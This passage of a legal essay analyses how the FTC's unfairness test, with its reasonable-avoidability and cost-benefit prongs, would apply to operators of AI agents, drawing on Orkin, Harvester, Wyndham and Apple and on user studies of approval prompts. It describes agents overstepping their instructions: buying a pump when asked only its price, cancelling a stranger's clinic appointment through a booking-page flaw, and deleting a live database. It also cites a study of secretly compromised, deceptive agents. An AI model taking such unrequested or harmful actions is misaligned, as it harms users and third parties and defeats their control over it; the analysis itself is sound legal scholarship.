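A company's practice can cause a large, well-documented loss and still be lawful if the people who lost money could reasonably have avoided it. Operators of AI agents will probably rely on this part of the unfairness test more than any other, because everyone who uses an agent has at least chosen to use it.

### Why the law leaves some losses with consumers

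The avoidability requirement limits the FTC to cases where a seller obstructs free choice. In 1980 the agency gave as examples sellers who withhold price or performance data or never collect it, sellers who coerce customers (like the servicemen who took customers' furnaces apart), and sellers who press fraudulent cures on seriously ill cancer patients.

Beales thinks the agency should leave alone the harm from products like fast food and fast cars. These products arguably do more harm than good, but people buy them knowing roughly what the risks are. He thinks any ban should come from Congress, and that unwise choices call for educating consumers rather than suing sellers.

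Handing a task to an agent falls somewhere between these examples. A person does it freely, but she may know far less about how agents go wrong than a driver knows about the risks of speed. An operator that never measures how often its agent buys things without being asked also resembles the seller who fails to collect performance data, because customers cannot compare it with a more careful rival.

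### The two questions in *Orkin*

The clearest method for deciding whether people could have avoided a loss comes from the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988). Between 1966 and 1975, Orkin, a pest control firm, sold termite guarantees that lasted for the lifetime of a building as long as the customer paid a fixed annual fee. In August 1980 it began telling about 207,000 of these customers that the fee would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater.

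The FTC reasoned that people can prevent harm if they can see it coming and have some way to stop it, and can limit the damage afterwards only if they know how. It found that the customers could neither have foreseen and prevented the harm nor have undone it afterwards, and the court agreed.

Orkin's customers had no reason to expect the increase, because their contracts mentioned a change of fee only if the owner altered the building. Orkin replied that customers could have used its "accommodation program", which eventually restored the old fee for about 21,500 people. But the program helped only those who complained, and Orkin did not tell the others that complaining might work. At first it told branch managers to ask customers who had a pamphlet promising a fixed fee to read out the exact words. If the wording matched, the managers were to blame a computer mistake.

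Orkin also argued that customers could have moved to a competitor. Some competitors were willing to take over the contracts at the same fee, but Orkin had no evidence that any of them would promise not to raise the fee later. The FTC added that finding a reliable firm and making a new agreement would also have burdened customers.

A footnote in the opinion quotes the FTC's earlier decision about International Harvester's tractors. Under that decision, whether people can reasonably avoid a harm depends on whether they know what steps to take and whether they "understand the necessity of actually taking those steps". The farmers could have left the fuel cap closed, but they did not know that opening it on a hot tractor could send fuel spraying out. The second condition helps the FTC in a case about agents, because the operator will mostly argue that the user could have taken steps to avoid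 the harm.

A precaution must also be practical for an ordinary person. The 1980 statement focused on expense, but finding a new pest control firm mostly takes time, so the time and attention a person spends supervising an agent should count as well.

### The operator's argument

The user in the pump case had asked only for a price, and the operator had not turned on the setting that would have made the agent ask before paying.

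The operator would argue that the user had reason to expect trouble and did not use an easy way to prevent it. She chose the agent when she could have looked for the pump herself. The operator warned her at sign-up that the agent makes mistakes, and the app let her require approval before every payment.

All of those facts may be true, and Beales's principle that the FTC should respect a choice people could have made differently gives the conclusion some support. But the operator infers too much from each fact.

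### What the user chose

A user who installs a shopping agent makes a real choice, but she does not choose to buy a pump. Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher point out in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, that consumer law assumes "a person is deliberating" somewhere in the transaction. In the pump case, the user deliberated only when she set up the agent, perhaps months earlier, and only about shopping in general. An early choice can cover later purchases, as a standing order for coffee does, but only if the person could foresee that kind of purchase when she made the choice.

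The statutory test is whether consumers "themselves" could have avoided the injury, which is a reason to look only at what the human user knew and could do. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* provides another reason, because it treats software as a mere instrument. An operator might argue that the agent acts for the user, so whatever it knew or could have done counts as hers. Agency law often treats a person as knowing what her human agent knows, but applying that rule here would have the odd result of blaming the user for failing to restrain software that the operator built and ran.

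### What a general warning tells her

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" might lead a user to expect the agent to pick the wrong model of pump or overlook a cheaper one, but it gives her little reason to expect the agent to treat a question about price as an order. If such a general notice were enough to make harm reasonably avoidable, every operator would print one, and almost no mistake by an agent could be unfair.

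Experiments also give reason to doubt that general warnings make people careful. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. About three quarters of the participants felt confident they could perceive AI risks, but only 8.6% noticed the deception. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. The researchers concluded that warnings work better if they interrupt the user and are easy to check. However, ordinary agent mistakes may be easier to catch than these deliberate deceptions.

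A specific warning would deserve more weight. If the operator warned the user, on the screen where she enters her card details, that the agent sometimes buys items people have only asked about, and put the approval setting next to that warning, she would understand why the setting matters, as the FTC required in the tractor case. The operator would have a much better defence, although it would also have admitted that it knew of the problem.

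### How well people supervise agents

The operator's argument about approval assumes that people use approval prompts to stop mistakes. Most measurements of whether they do come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure proves little alone, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt partway through each coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

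Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it would replace prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, a company with results like these could hardly argue in court that its users would have avoided a loss by reading the prompts.

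Many people stop answering prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, automatic approval was on, a setting people accepted because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that Anthropic and Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

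People also miss errors when they do look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, much as a general warning would. Participants still handed in the faulty code in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an operator could not assume that its regular customers supervise better than its new ones.

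Participants became more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after the failure, but only one of eleven when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only a rough guide.

Tasks closer to everyday life gave similar results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people using a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six of those, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and had guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer. The researchers then designed a clearer display, which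 helped people find errors faster. But their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that supervising an agent is harder than doing the task alone, because the user has to pursue her own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy and anticipating what each step might lead to. Some products require users to supervise the agent on sensitive websites, a feature OpenAI's Operator calls "watch mode". Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and cautioned that a user who has to watch may still be distracted, like the driver of a car that mostly steers itself.

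Constant supervision also defeats the purpose of buying an agent. In Grunde-McLaughlin's first study, eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. A company that attracts customers with that convenience has a weak argument that they should have watched every step.

### One question before payment

The evidence is better for the operator when the agent asks about something people understand, such as spending money. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. The group that had to approve or refuse every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. About two thirds of this group refused each of the two small purchases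 among them, a $25 airport lounge pass and $12 travel insurance.

That is far better than 13.6%, and the real figure for harmful purchases may be higher, because nobody in Yan's study was spending real money and some people who approved the lounge pass may have wanted it. Participants were much less resistant to an unrequested call to the airport, which 30 of 34 approved, probably because it looked helpful and cost nothing.

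*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also found that supervision helps. Its 22 participants did eight web tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others, and each task contained a manipulative design. People avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors in ten of the sixteen tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They almost always checked the agent's work when it asked them to, for instance before it placed an order, but they paid less attention to everything else on the page. One participant said the agent had clicked an item and "I did not even see other ones."

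Requiring approval before a payment is therefore a practicable precaution, while constant supervision is not. People in Yan's study who approved every action spent a total of 142 seconds doing so, about eight seconds per action. At that speed, one prompt before each purchase adds little delay, but 300 prompts in a programming session would take forty minutes. Operators can help users by asking rarely and about things that matter. Users of Claude Code refuse only 3% of individual requests but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans.

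The evidence on prompts can weaken both sides' arguments in court. If an operator argues that a missing confirmation step caused no loss because nobody reads prompts, it cannot easily also claim that the user could have protected herself by switching them on. The FTC can argue that nobody should expect a person to review hundreds of requests, but if it blames a missing prompt for the pump, it has to accept that this prompt would have worked.

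### A setting that few people know about

If the approval setting would have stopped the purchase, the user's ability to avoid the loss depends on whether she knew about the setting and why she might need it. In the Amazon case, parental controls that parents had to find for themselves did not make the charges avoidable. Orkin's customers likewise could not use a refund scheme that the company had not told them about.

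People often do not look through menus, which weakens an operator's argument that the user could have found the setting there. One task in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* preselected an option that was against the user's interests, and only a third of the people who did the task alone avoided it. The groups were small, but the result fits the general experience that most people keep default settings.

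The operator also chose a default that most of its customers would probably have rejected. Yan had another group set rules for the agent in advance, and 31 of the 35 told it to ask before spending money. An operator that sets its app to spend without asking is therefore relying on its customers not to notice. The operator could rebut this if its records showed that most users opened the setting and left it off.

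Users' opinions about how much control they had would be weaker evidence. People in Yan's study felt about equally in control whichever way they supervised the agent, even though the group that wrote its own rules stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions. A survey in which 90% of an operator's customers say they feel in control of the agent would therefore not show that they could have avoided the loss.

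### When delegation is an informed bargain

Some people knowingly accept an agent's risks, and the unfairness test should leave their losses with them. Suppose a freelance programmer reads a notice that her coding agent may delete files when its permission checks are off. She switches them off anyway, because answering its prompts takes her an hour a day, and the agent deletes a week's work. She knew what kind of harm was possible, had a practical way to prevent it and made a sensible choice that turned out badly. If the FTC sued over this, it would be second-guessing her in the way Beales warns against.

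Many heavy users appear to accept this tradeoff knowingly. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent approve more of its own actions but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. They seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

Harm should count as reasonably avoidable when the user made the choice herself, on a screen that showed her what she was giving up, and the harm was of the kind the screen described. Someone who lets an agent spend up to $20 without asking has accepted the risk of a bad $15 purchase, but not the risk that it will send her medical records to a stranger.

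The alternative also has to be usable. If a company's app asks for approval 300 times a day, a customer who turns the prompts off may be choosing only between an unsafe product and a useless one. The company would say she could have stopped using the agent, and a tiresome product is not in itself unfair. But if the company could have asked only about payments and deletions, its own design pushed her into the risk, which looks like the kind of obstacle the FTC described in 1980.

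Full delegation was rare among the ordinary people in Yan's study. One group wrote 140 rules for the agent, and only 10 let it act without asking. A court should therefore be slow to assume that typical customers have accepted the same trade-off as the programmer. If an operator showed that 800 of its 4,000 affected customers had switched approval off after a clear explanation, the FTC could leave out those customers' losses and still sue over the losses of the other 3,200.

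### Shopping without an agent

Capable agents could also weaken the unfairness claims of people who do not use one. Bartholomew and Becher note that an agent can read impenetrable terms of service, track a product's price history and digest thousands of reviews. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), Bartholomew adds that agents could help people resist sales tricks such as "trending now" labels. A gym that hides a two-year renewal on page nine of its contract might then argue that the harm was reasonably avoidable because any customer could have had an AI model find the clause in a minute.

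The argument has some force because the FTC excused consumers from hiring experts on the grounds that experts cost too much, and a cheap AI model that can read a contract removes much of that excuse. But the customer also needs a reason to check, and a person who thinks she is signing an ordinary monthly membership has none. The gym hid the clause because it expected people to miss it, and a tool that can find the clause does not remove the obstacle the gym created.

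Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola Law School, objects to requiring consumers to acquire technology to fight the technology that businesses use. She told Bloomberg Law that businesses would win that contest. Businesses can also keep agents out. Amazon has sued Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers, and a seller that blocks agents could hardly argue that a customer should have used one. Agents also protect consumers imperfectly, because manipulative designs often fool them too.

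Many people do not want to shop through AI. In a 2025 Statista survey, nearly a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 39 said they liked using it. If a court accepted both the gym's argument and the pump operator's, a shopper would be at fault whether or not they used an agent.

The argument has some force when a contract is complicated but honest. A phone company may offer forty plans, each with clear terms, and a customer may overpay by $15 a month because comparing them would have taken her an afternoon. If an AI model can now reliably pick the best plan in a minute, it becomes harder to say that she had no practical way to avoid overpaying. That claim would become harder to make sooner for a business with its own purchasing staff than for a private customer. If the seller has concealed something, the buyer's tools should make no difference.

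### The pump and the clinic

The user who asked only for the price of the pump probably could not reasonably have avoided the purchase. The approval setting would very likely have prevented it, since most people in Yan's study refused purchases they had not asked for, and answering the approval request would have taken seconds. But the operator left the setting off, and a general warning about mistakes gave her no reason to look for it. Her case would be much weaker if the operator had told her at sign-up that the agent sometimes treats questions as orders and had asked her to choose whether to turn the setting on.

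Returning the pump would undo only part of the harm. If the operator refunded return costs to customers who complained but did not tell the others they could get a refund, its policy would be no better than Orkin's. Sending all buyers a notice with a button to reverse the order for free would give them a real way to avoid the loss, if it reached them in time.

A second unwanted purchase a month later would be harder to blame on the operator, because by then the user would know what the agent does and could change the setting once. The finding that people's caution fades quickly would not help her case much, since the setting works whether or not she stays alert.

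In the clinic case, an agent cancels another patient's appointment to free a slot for its user. The operator's argument does not apply to that patient, because he did not choose the agent, see its warnings or have access to its settings. He could have protected himself only by ringing the clinic every day to check that his booking still existed, and he had no reason to do so. For the same reason, he could not be expected to have his own agent watch the booking.

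The user's choices cannot count against the patient. If "consumers themselves" meant consumers as a group, one person's carelessness could excuse harm to everyone else. The user could not have protected the patient even with every approval prompt switched on, because the user would have seen a request to confirm an appointment on Tuesday morning and agreed to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem with approving agents' actions, since the action itself may not contain the information a person needs to judge it.

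After the cancellation, the patient could have waited six weeks instead of paying for a private consultation, but an appeals court is unlikely to treat putting up with an illness as a reasonable way to avoid harm. If the clinic had told him at once and offered him a slot the next day, and he had ignored the message, he could reasonably have avoided most of the loss.

The operator could make a version of its argument against the clinic, if a court would treat the clinic as a consumer. The agent got in through a flaw in the clinic's booking page. If the software's maker had published a fix months earlier, the operator could fairly say that the clinic knew of the danger and could easily have removed it. If nobody had discovered the flaw before the agent did, the clinic had no more warning than its patient.

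## Weighing benefits against harm

Even if users could not have avoided a loss, the operator can still win an unfairness case if the practice that caused the loss did more good than harm. The harm and the good are rarely measured in the same units. The harm may be burns, lost money or deleted records, while the benefit may be a few seconds saved on each of a million orders.

### A rare hazard and a late warning

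The FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) gives the fullest early explanation of the balance. The company built about 1.3 million gasoline-powered tractors after 1939, with the fuel tank just above and behind the engine. Heat could build up pressure in the tank, and a farmer who then loosened the cap could release a jet of hot fuel, which rose twenty feet in one company test. Of more than 90 known incidents, twelve caused serious burns, and one of the victims died. That is fewer than one serious burn injury for every 100,000 tractors in over forty years.

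By 1963 Harvester knew enough that it should have warned its customers, but its early efforts hardly reached them. It sent dealers a bulletin in 1958, but dealers seldom passed bulletins on. In 1963 it added a line to the manuals for new tractors. In 1976 it designed a warning decal, but it built only 980 gasoline tractors after 1975. In 1980 it wrote to 630,000 customers, explained the danger and offered a free cap that prevented it. The programme cost about $2.8 million, or roughly $4.40 a customer.

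The commissioners had "no doubt" that the balance favoured a warning. If a programme on that scale had prevented all twelve injuries, it would have cost about $233,000 per injury. They also thought a clearly worded passage in the operating manual might have been enough. They declined to put an exact price on an injury or a life, and in close cases about physical safety they gave consumers the benefit of the doubt. But they would not have made a company spend millions "to prevent a bruised elbow".

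They insisted on weighing costs because a seller leaves out an almost infinite number of facts. There are dozens of ways to get hurt on a tractor, and a television advertisement that mentioned everything a buyer might want to know would be all disclaimers. Similarly, operators of AI agents could always have added one more check, so the FTC has to show that the particular check it wants is worth its cost.

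### Evidence for a rule about loans

The FTC's Credit Practices Rule of 1984 banned several harsh terms in consumer loan contracts. One let a lender collect directly from the borrower's employer (a wage assignment), and another let a lender seize furniture and other household goods the borrower already owned. Wald (1985), writing for the appeals court that reviewed the rule, traced it to two national studies of consumer credit, one by a commission that Congress set up in 1968. The FTC also heard from people on both sides, including the Legal Aid Society of Cleveland, the Massachusetts attorney general's department, associations of lenders, credit unions and car dealers, and two economists (Federal Register, 1984).

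Lenders argued that without these terms they would have to charge more or turn away riskier borrowers. Cheaper and easier credit benefits consumers, so the FTC had to answer this argument. It replied that used furniture sells for very little, so the term was useful to lenders mainly as a threat, while a family that lost its furniture lost far more than the lender gained. Lenders could also still sue and collect in other ways.

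The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule against a challenge by the lenders' association and South Carolina's consumer agency in *American Financial Services Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985). The FTC had not reduced the benefits and harms to a single dollar figure, and the court did not require it to. Herrine describes Judge Tamm's dissent as the only judicial attempt he knows of to hold an agency to something like a consumer sovereignty reading of the test, and notes that courts have largely ignored it.

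What the FTC weighed matters more for AI agents than the volume of evidence. It asked what borrowers would lose if lenders could no longer use one contract term but kept everything else, rather than whether consumer lending as a whole does more good than harm, which it plainly does.

### Probability, size and the cost of better security

Hackers broke into the hotel chain Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the breaches exposed the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers, and that Wyndham had failed to use encryption, firewalls and hard-to-guess passwords, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses the Third Circuit Upholding the U.S. Federal Trade Commission's* (2015). The alleged fraudulent charges exceeded $10 million.

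Wyndham objected that it had no notice of what level of security the law required. In August 2015 the Third Circuit replied that the statute itself gives companies notice to expect a cost-benefit analysis. Truth on the Market's *Wyndham Decision Highlights FTC Role in Cybersecurity* (2015) quotes the court as weighing "the probability and expected size" of unavoidable harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers.

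The comparison resembles Judge Learned Hand's formula from a 1947 negligence case, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a hotel chain has a 10% chance each year of a breach that would cost its guests $3 million. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, so a firewall that would prevent the breach is worth buying at $50,000 a year but not at $500,000.

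The court held that a company is not "entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls" (quoted in *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority*). Wyndham's case was not close, because it had been hacked repeatedly. The National Law Review's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham* reports the court's view that Wyndham was on notice after the second attack at the latest. An operator that keeps its agent unchanged after a second wave of complaints would be in much the same position.

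The ruling is a limited guide because the court decided only whether the FTC's case could go ahead. Wyndham settled a few months later, so no judge ever quantified the benefits and harms.

### Apple's fifteen minutes

FTC commissioners disagreed most sharply about how to weigh benefits against harm in a case about children's games. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2014), alleged that when a parent typed a password to approve one purchase in a game, Apple often allowed further purchases for fifteen minutes without asking again, and did not tell the parent about this window. One girl spent $2,600 in a game called "Tap Pet Hotel". Tens of thousands of people had complained since March 2011. Apple settled without admitting the allegations, agreed to refund at least $32.5 million, and promised to get informed consent before charging. The commissioners voted 3–1 to accept the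 settlement, with Joshua Wright dissenting.

*Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014) stresses that the two objected to Apple's failure to disclose the fifteen-minute window, not to the window itself. The settlement let Apple keep the window if it told parents what they were approving, which would take only a few words on an existing prompt. Ramirez and Brill called the burden of adding those words "de minimis", or too small to matter.

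Wright accepted that some parents had lost money, but thought the FTC was overriding a design that suited nearly everyone. Apple had just passed 50 billion app downloads, so even 200,000 complaints would be four per million downloads. He argued that a clean screen with few interruptions is a large part of what people pay Apple for, and that extra guidance slightly inconveniences every user to protect a few. FTC staff had not surveyed customers or tested their reactions to different disclosures, so he saw no basis for believing the extra guidance would make them better off.

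He then tried to calculate how small the burden on other customers would have to be for a disclosure to be worthwhile. He assumed that unauthorised purchases came to $325 million, ten times the agreed refunds, or about 0.08% of Apple's sales of phones, tablets and music players. He also assumed that every affected parent got a refund and spent half an hour on it, worth $11.95 at average earnings. A loss of $11.95 on 0.08% of transactions averages about one cent per transaction. On these assumptions, a disclosure would do more harm than good if the annoyance to other customers was worth more than that.

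Wright's break-even point of a penny per transaction is too low because he divided by sales that included phones, and people buying a phone don't see a password prompt for a game. By his own figures, unauthorised purchases were about 4.6% of App Store sales, and putting that share into the same formula raises the break-even point to about 58 cents. Few people would pay that much to avoid reading a sentence. The formula also leaves out parents who never noticed the charge or never asked for their money back, and Ramirez and Brill had reason to believe there were many. Wright's complaint about the missing survey is fairer, because the majority had not measured how much a few words would burden users, though it was probably right that the burden was almost nothing.

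### The whole product or the missing safeguard

The commissioners disagreed about which benefits to weigh against the harm. Wright counted the value of Apple's platform, including its disclosures. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen, who voted with the majority, replied that this was the wrong comparison. The practice at issue was the failure to disclose the window, so only the benefits of not disclosing it counted. People could have enjoyed their iPhones even if Apple had disclosed the window.

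Ohlhausen has the better reading of the statute, because section 45(n) concerns the injury and the benefits of the same "act or practice". That reading also fits the credit rule, where the FTC weighed one contract term rather than all lending, and the Wyndham ruling, where the court compared a given level of security with a stronger one. Judge Coughenour took the same approach to Amazon's in-app charges in 2016. Wright's point about design still matters here. If a safeguard irritates every user, that irritation should be weighed against the safeguard's benefits.

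For AI agents, the choice between the two comparisons decides most cases before anyone looks at the evidence. A good agent could bring very large benefits. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists time saved on searching and comparing, help in negotiating terms and challenging unfair charges, easier switching between services, and the kind of help that now comes mainly from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Much of this is still a forecast, but the time saved alone would outweigh a modest number of mistaken orders. If the comparison counts the benefits of the whole product, almost any popular agent passes.

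If only the missing safeguard is weighed, an operator has to explain how its users benefited from not having it. With the unwanted dishwasher pump, users were saved one tap per order. At PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the live database in nine seconds, a second check before the deletion would have taken someone a moment, and few companies delete a live database more than once or twice a year. In the clinic case, a rule against altering strangers' bookings would have denied the user only an appointment he had no right to.

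When no safeguard would work, the FTC should weigh the harm against the benefits of the whole product. Suppose an agent misreads one request in 500, users approve the mistakes as readily as the correct orders, and nobody knows how to prevent or catch more of the errors. The FTC could then stop the harm only by taking the agent off the market, so it would have to count everything users would lose. An operator that makes this argument should have to show that it looked for a safeguard and tested it.

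### An invented example

In a hypothetical example of the comparison, a shopping agent makes 1,000,000 purchases a month, and 0.5% of them are unwanted. Each unwanted purchase costs the user $40 after any refund. That is 5,000 unwanted purchases and a loss of $200,000 a month.

The operator could add a confirmation step that takes five seconds. Across a million purchases, that is about 1,389 hours of users' time, worth about $27,800 at $20 an hour, or 2.8 cents a purchase. If the step stops 60% of the loss, which is roughly the share of excessive actions that people blocked in Yan's experiment, it saves $120,000, more than four times its cost. An operator that left it out would have a hard time defending the decision.

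The result is very different if the benefit of the whole agent is weighed against the same loss. If each purchase saves the user ten minutes of shopping, the agent produces about $3.3 million of benefit a month, nearly seventeen times the loss. The benefit would outweigh the loss even if one purchase in twelve went wrong. But users would get almost all of that benefit with the confirmation step too, so it doesn't justify omitting the step.

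The step costs users 2.8 cents of time per purchase and prevents 60% of the $40 loss from each unwanted order, or $24. It breaks even when about 0.12% of purchases, or one in 860, are unwanted. Below that rate, users as a group lose more in time than they save in money.

Applying the step only to large purchases moves the break-even point. Suppose a fifth of purchases cost more than $50, and mistakes among them account for $130,000 of the $200,000 loss. Asking users about only those purchases takes 278 hours of their time. The table compares the two designs at the original error rate and at one-fifth of that rate.

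| Unwanted purchases | When the agent asks | Cost of users' time | Loss prevented | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Every purchase | $27,800 | $120,000 | $92,200 |
| 0.5% | Purchases over $50 | $5,600 | $78,000 | $72,400 |
| 0.1% | Every purchase | $27,800 | $24,000 | −$3,800 |
| 0.1% | Purchases over $50 | $5,600 | $15,600 | $10,000 |

Asking about every purchase is better at the higher error rate, but at the lower rate it does slightly more harm than good, while asking only about large purchases is still worthwhile. People also read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. If asking only about large purchases raised the share of large mistakes that users catch from 60% to just over 75%, it would be the better choice at both rates.

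Lost orders are probably a bigger concern for the operator than the time users spend on confirmation. An agent that has to ask may wait hours for an answer while the concert sells out or the price rises. If users value each lost purchase at $5 more than its price, the confirmation step at the 0.5% error rate stops being worthwhile once delay prevents about 1.8% of orders. An operator could easily measure these losses by giving the step to a random half of its users for a month, and a court would be entitled to ask why it had not done so.

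### Error rates that change with each release

A developer may release several models in a year, and each can make the agent better or worse at telling a question from an order. In the example, if a new model cut unwanted purchases from 0.5% to 0.1%, the universal step would go from saving much more than it costs to saving slightly less. The next model might reverse this. By the time a complaint about an agent's behaviour in March reaches a judge, the developer may have replaced the model three times, and figures for the current model would be weak evidence of whether the practice was unfair in March.

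A lower error rate does not necessarily mean a smaller loss, because people trust a better agent with bigger jobs. If unwanted orders fall from 0.5% to 0.1% of purchases while the average loss per unwanted order rises from $40 to $200, the expected loss per purchase is still 20 cents. In this example the step pays for itself whenever the expected loss is above about 4.6 cents, so expected loss is a better figure to track than the error rate alone.

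Changing technology has mattered more to remedies than to liability. The FTC found that International Harvester had broken the law but issued no order, partly because the industry had switched to diesel engines. Apple's order was to last twenty years, though it allowed the company to seek changes if technology changed. An operator could reasonably argue that a fixed rule about prompts would be out of date within months, but this does not excuse its failure to add a prompt when its records showed that the agent needed one.

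### Rare losses that are very large

Suppose one purchase in a million empties a $50,000 savings account. The expected loss is five cents a purchase, which is enough to justify the confirmation step even if the agent never makes a small mistake, provided the step stops these losses as often as it stops other errors. But even a test of 100,000 purchases would probably miss such a case, so the operator could not tell whether the true rate was one in a million or one in ten million. At the lower rate, the expected loss is half a cent a purchase.

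The balance therefore depends most on the figure that is hardest to know. In the tractor decision, the commissioners used forty years of accident records as the best measure of risk, but said that without such experience they would rely on the best indirect evidence available. For an agent, that could be near misses, tests designed to provoke the failure, or what happened with similar products. The commissioners also gave consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases, but only where physical safety was at stake. That approach might apply to an agent that orders medicines, but probably not to one that books flights.

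An operator can often limit the damage from a rare but ruinous loss without knowing how likely it is. A $500 cap on what the agent can spend without asking doesn't affect the great majority of orders and makes the $50,000 loss nearly impossible. A judge doesn't need to know the exact probability of a disaster to see that a limit that burdens so few orders would have been worth having.

### Innovation and competition as benefits

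Wright relied heavily on the 1980 policy statement, which counts weaker incentives to innovate as a reason against a remedy. He argued that nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong with a complicated product, so software companies release it, watch what happens and fix what breaks. Apple had done this by adding a password prompt in March 2011, after the first complaints. Wright argued that if the law punishes companies for problems they did not anticipate, they will release less software, and release it later, which will leave consumers worse off.

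Ohlhausen agreed with the principle but did not think it helped Apple. The company had received more than ten thousand complaints by March 2011 and still had not told parents about the window. Its habit of releasing and revising products should have made the problem easier to fix. Her reply suggests a sensible limit for agents too. Innovation is a good reason to forgive an operator's first few thousand unexpected orders, but that reason is weak if the operator leaves the setting unchanged after complaints arrive.

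Wright also thought that Apple had "more than enough incentive" to disclose, because it wanted to keep its customers. Ramirez and Brill answered that customers cannot respond to a practice they do not know about, and that two-year phone contracts made it hard to leave. Switching agents may be easier than switching phones, which supports Wright's argument. But users can rarely compare error rates before they sign up, and an operator that earns a commission on every order also makes money from unwanted ones.

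The statute's phrase "or to competition" means that gains to the market also count as benefits. Agents that compare prices and move users between services put pressure on sellers, as Pattison and colleagues argue, and a confirmation step preserves nearly all of that pressure. The greater danger to competition is that small companies can't afford a safeguard. Suppose the step costs $20,000 to build and test. At the large company in the invented example, the savings to users would equal that sum in about a week. At a start-up whose agent makes 5,000 purchases a month, they would take three and a half years. Leaving out the step could therefore be unfair at the large company but defensible at the start-up, unless the developer that supplies both builds the step into its product.

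These arguments carry weight with the current FTC, which set aside the Rytr order partly because the original complaint had ignored the tool's benefits. A complaint about an agent would need to describe how the operator's design benefits users and explain why the safeguard would not undermine those benefits.

### The case for restraint

Manne (2016) argues in *FTC v Amazon* that judges and regulators are bad at weighing benefits against harm. He objects that the court treated a request for consent as "all benefit and no cost". Amazon had built its business on one-click buying, which customers love, and had spent heavily on studying how they shop. It also offered parents a control, Kindle FreeTime, that could switch off all in-app purchases. Manne thinks a company that competes for customers is more likely to find the right mix of protection and convenience than an agency with no experience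 designing apps.

TechFreedom's *Court Decision Gives FTC Sweeping Discretion to Second-Guess Web Design* makes a similar complaint. Berin Szóka, the think tank's president, accepted that the FTC should protect people from unauthorised purchases, but said that it had counted the hassle of refunds for a tiny percentage of parents and ignored the loss of simple design for everyone else. He feared that the web would fill with "accept here" pop-ups like those European privacy rules had produced.

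The pop-ups are the best argument for restraint because they show the problem with weighing safeguards one at a time. Each of ten prompts might prevent losses worth slightly more to users than the five seconds it takes. Together, the prompts would add fifty seconds to every purchase, and people would stop reading them, so each would prevent fewer losses than it would alone. The combined expense of many safeguards can also ruin a company. The administrative judge who first heard the International Harvester case refused to order warnings about every hazard of farm equipment because the cost might have put the company out of business. The FTC should therefore consider the safeguards a product already has, and it may do better to ask for one good prompt instead of three poor ones.

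Manne's trust in the company's own judgment is harder to accept when the company earns money from its agent's mistakes. Amazon took its share of each sale whether or not a parent had agreed to it. A company's design research shows what makes people buy more, but people would not always choose those purchases if they were paying attention. Manne's argument is much more convincing when the company is paid by subscription and loses customers over unwanted orders. It is also more convincing when the company can produce the research.

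### Whether efficiency is enough

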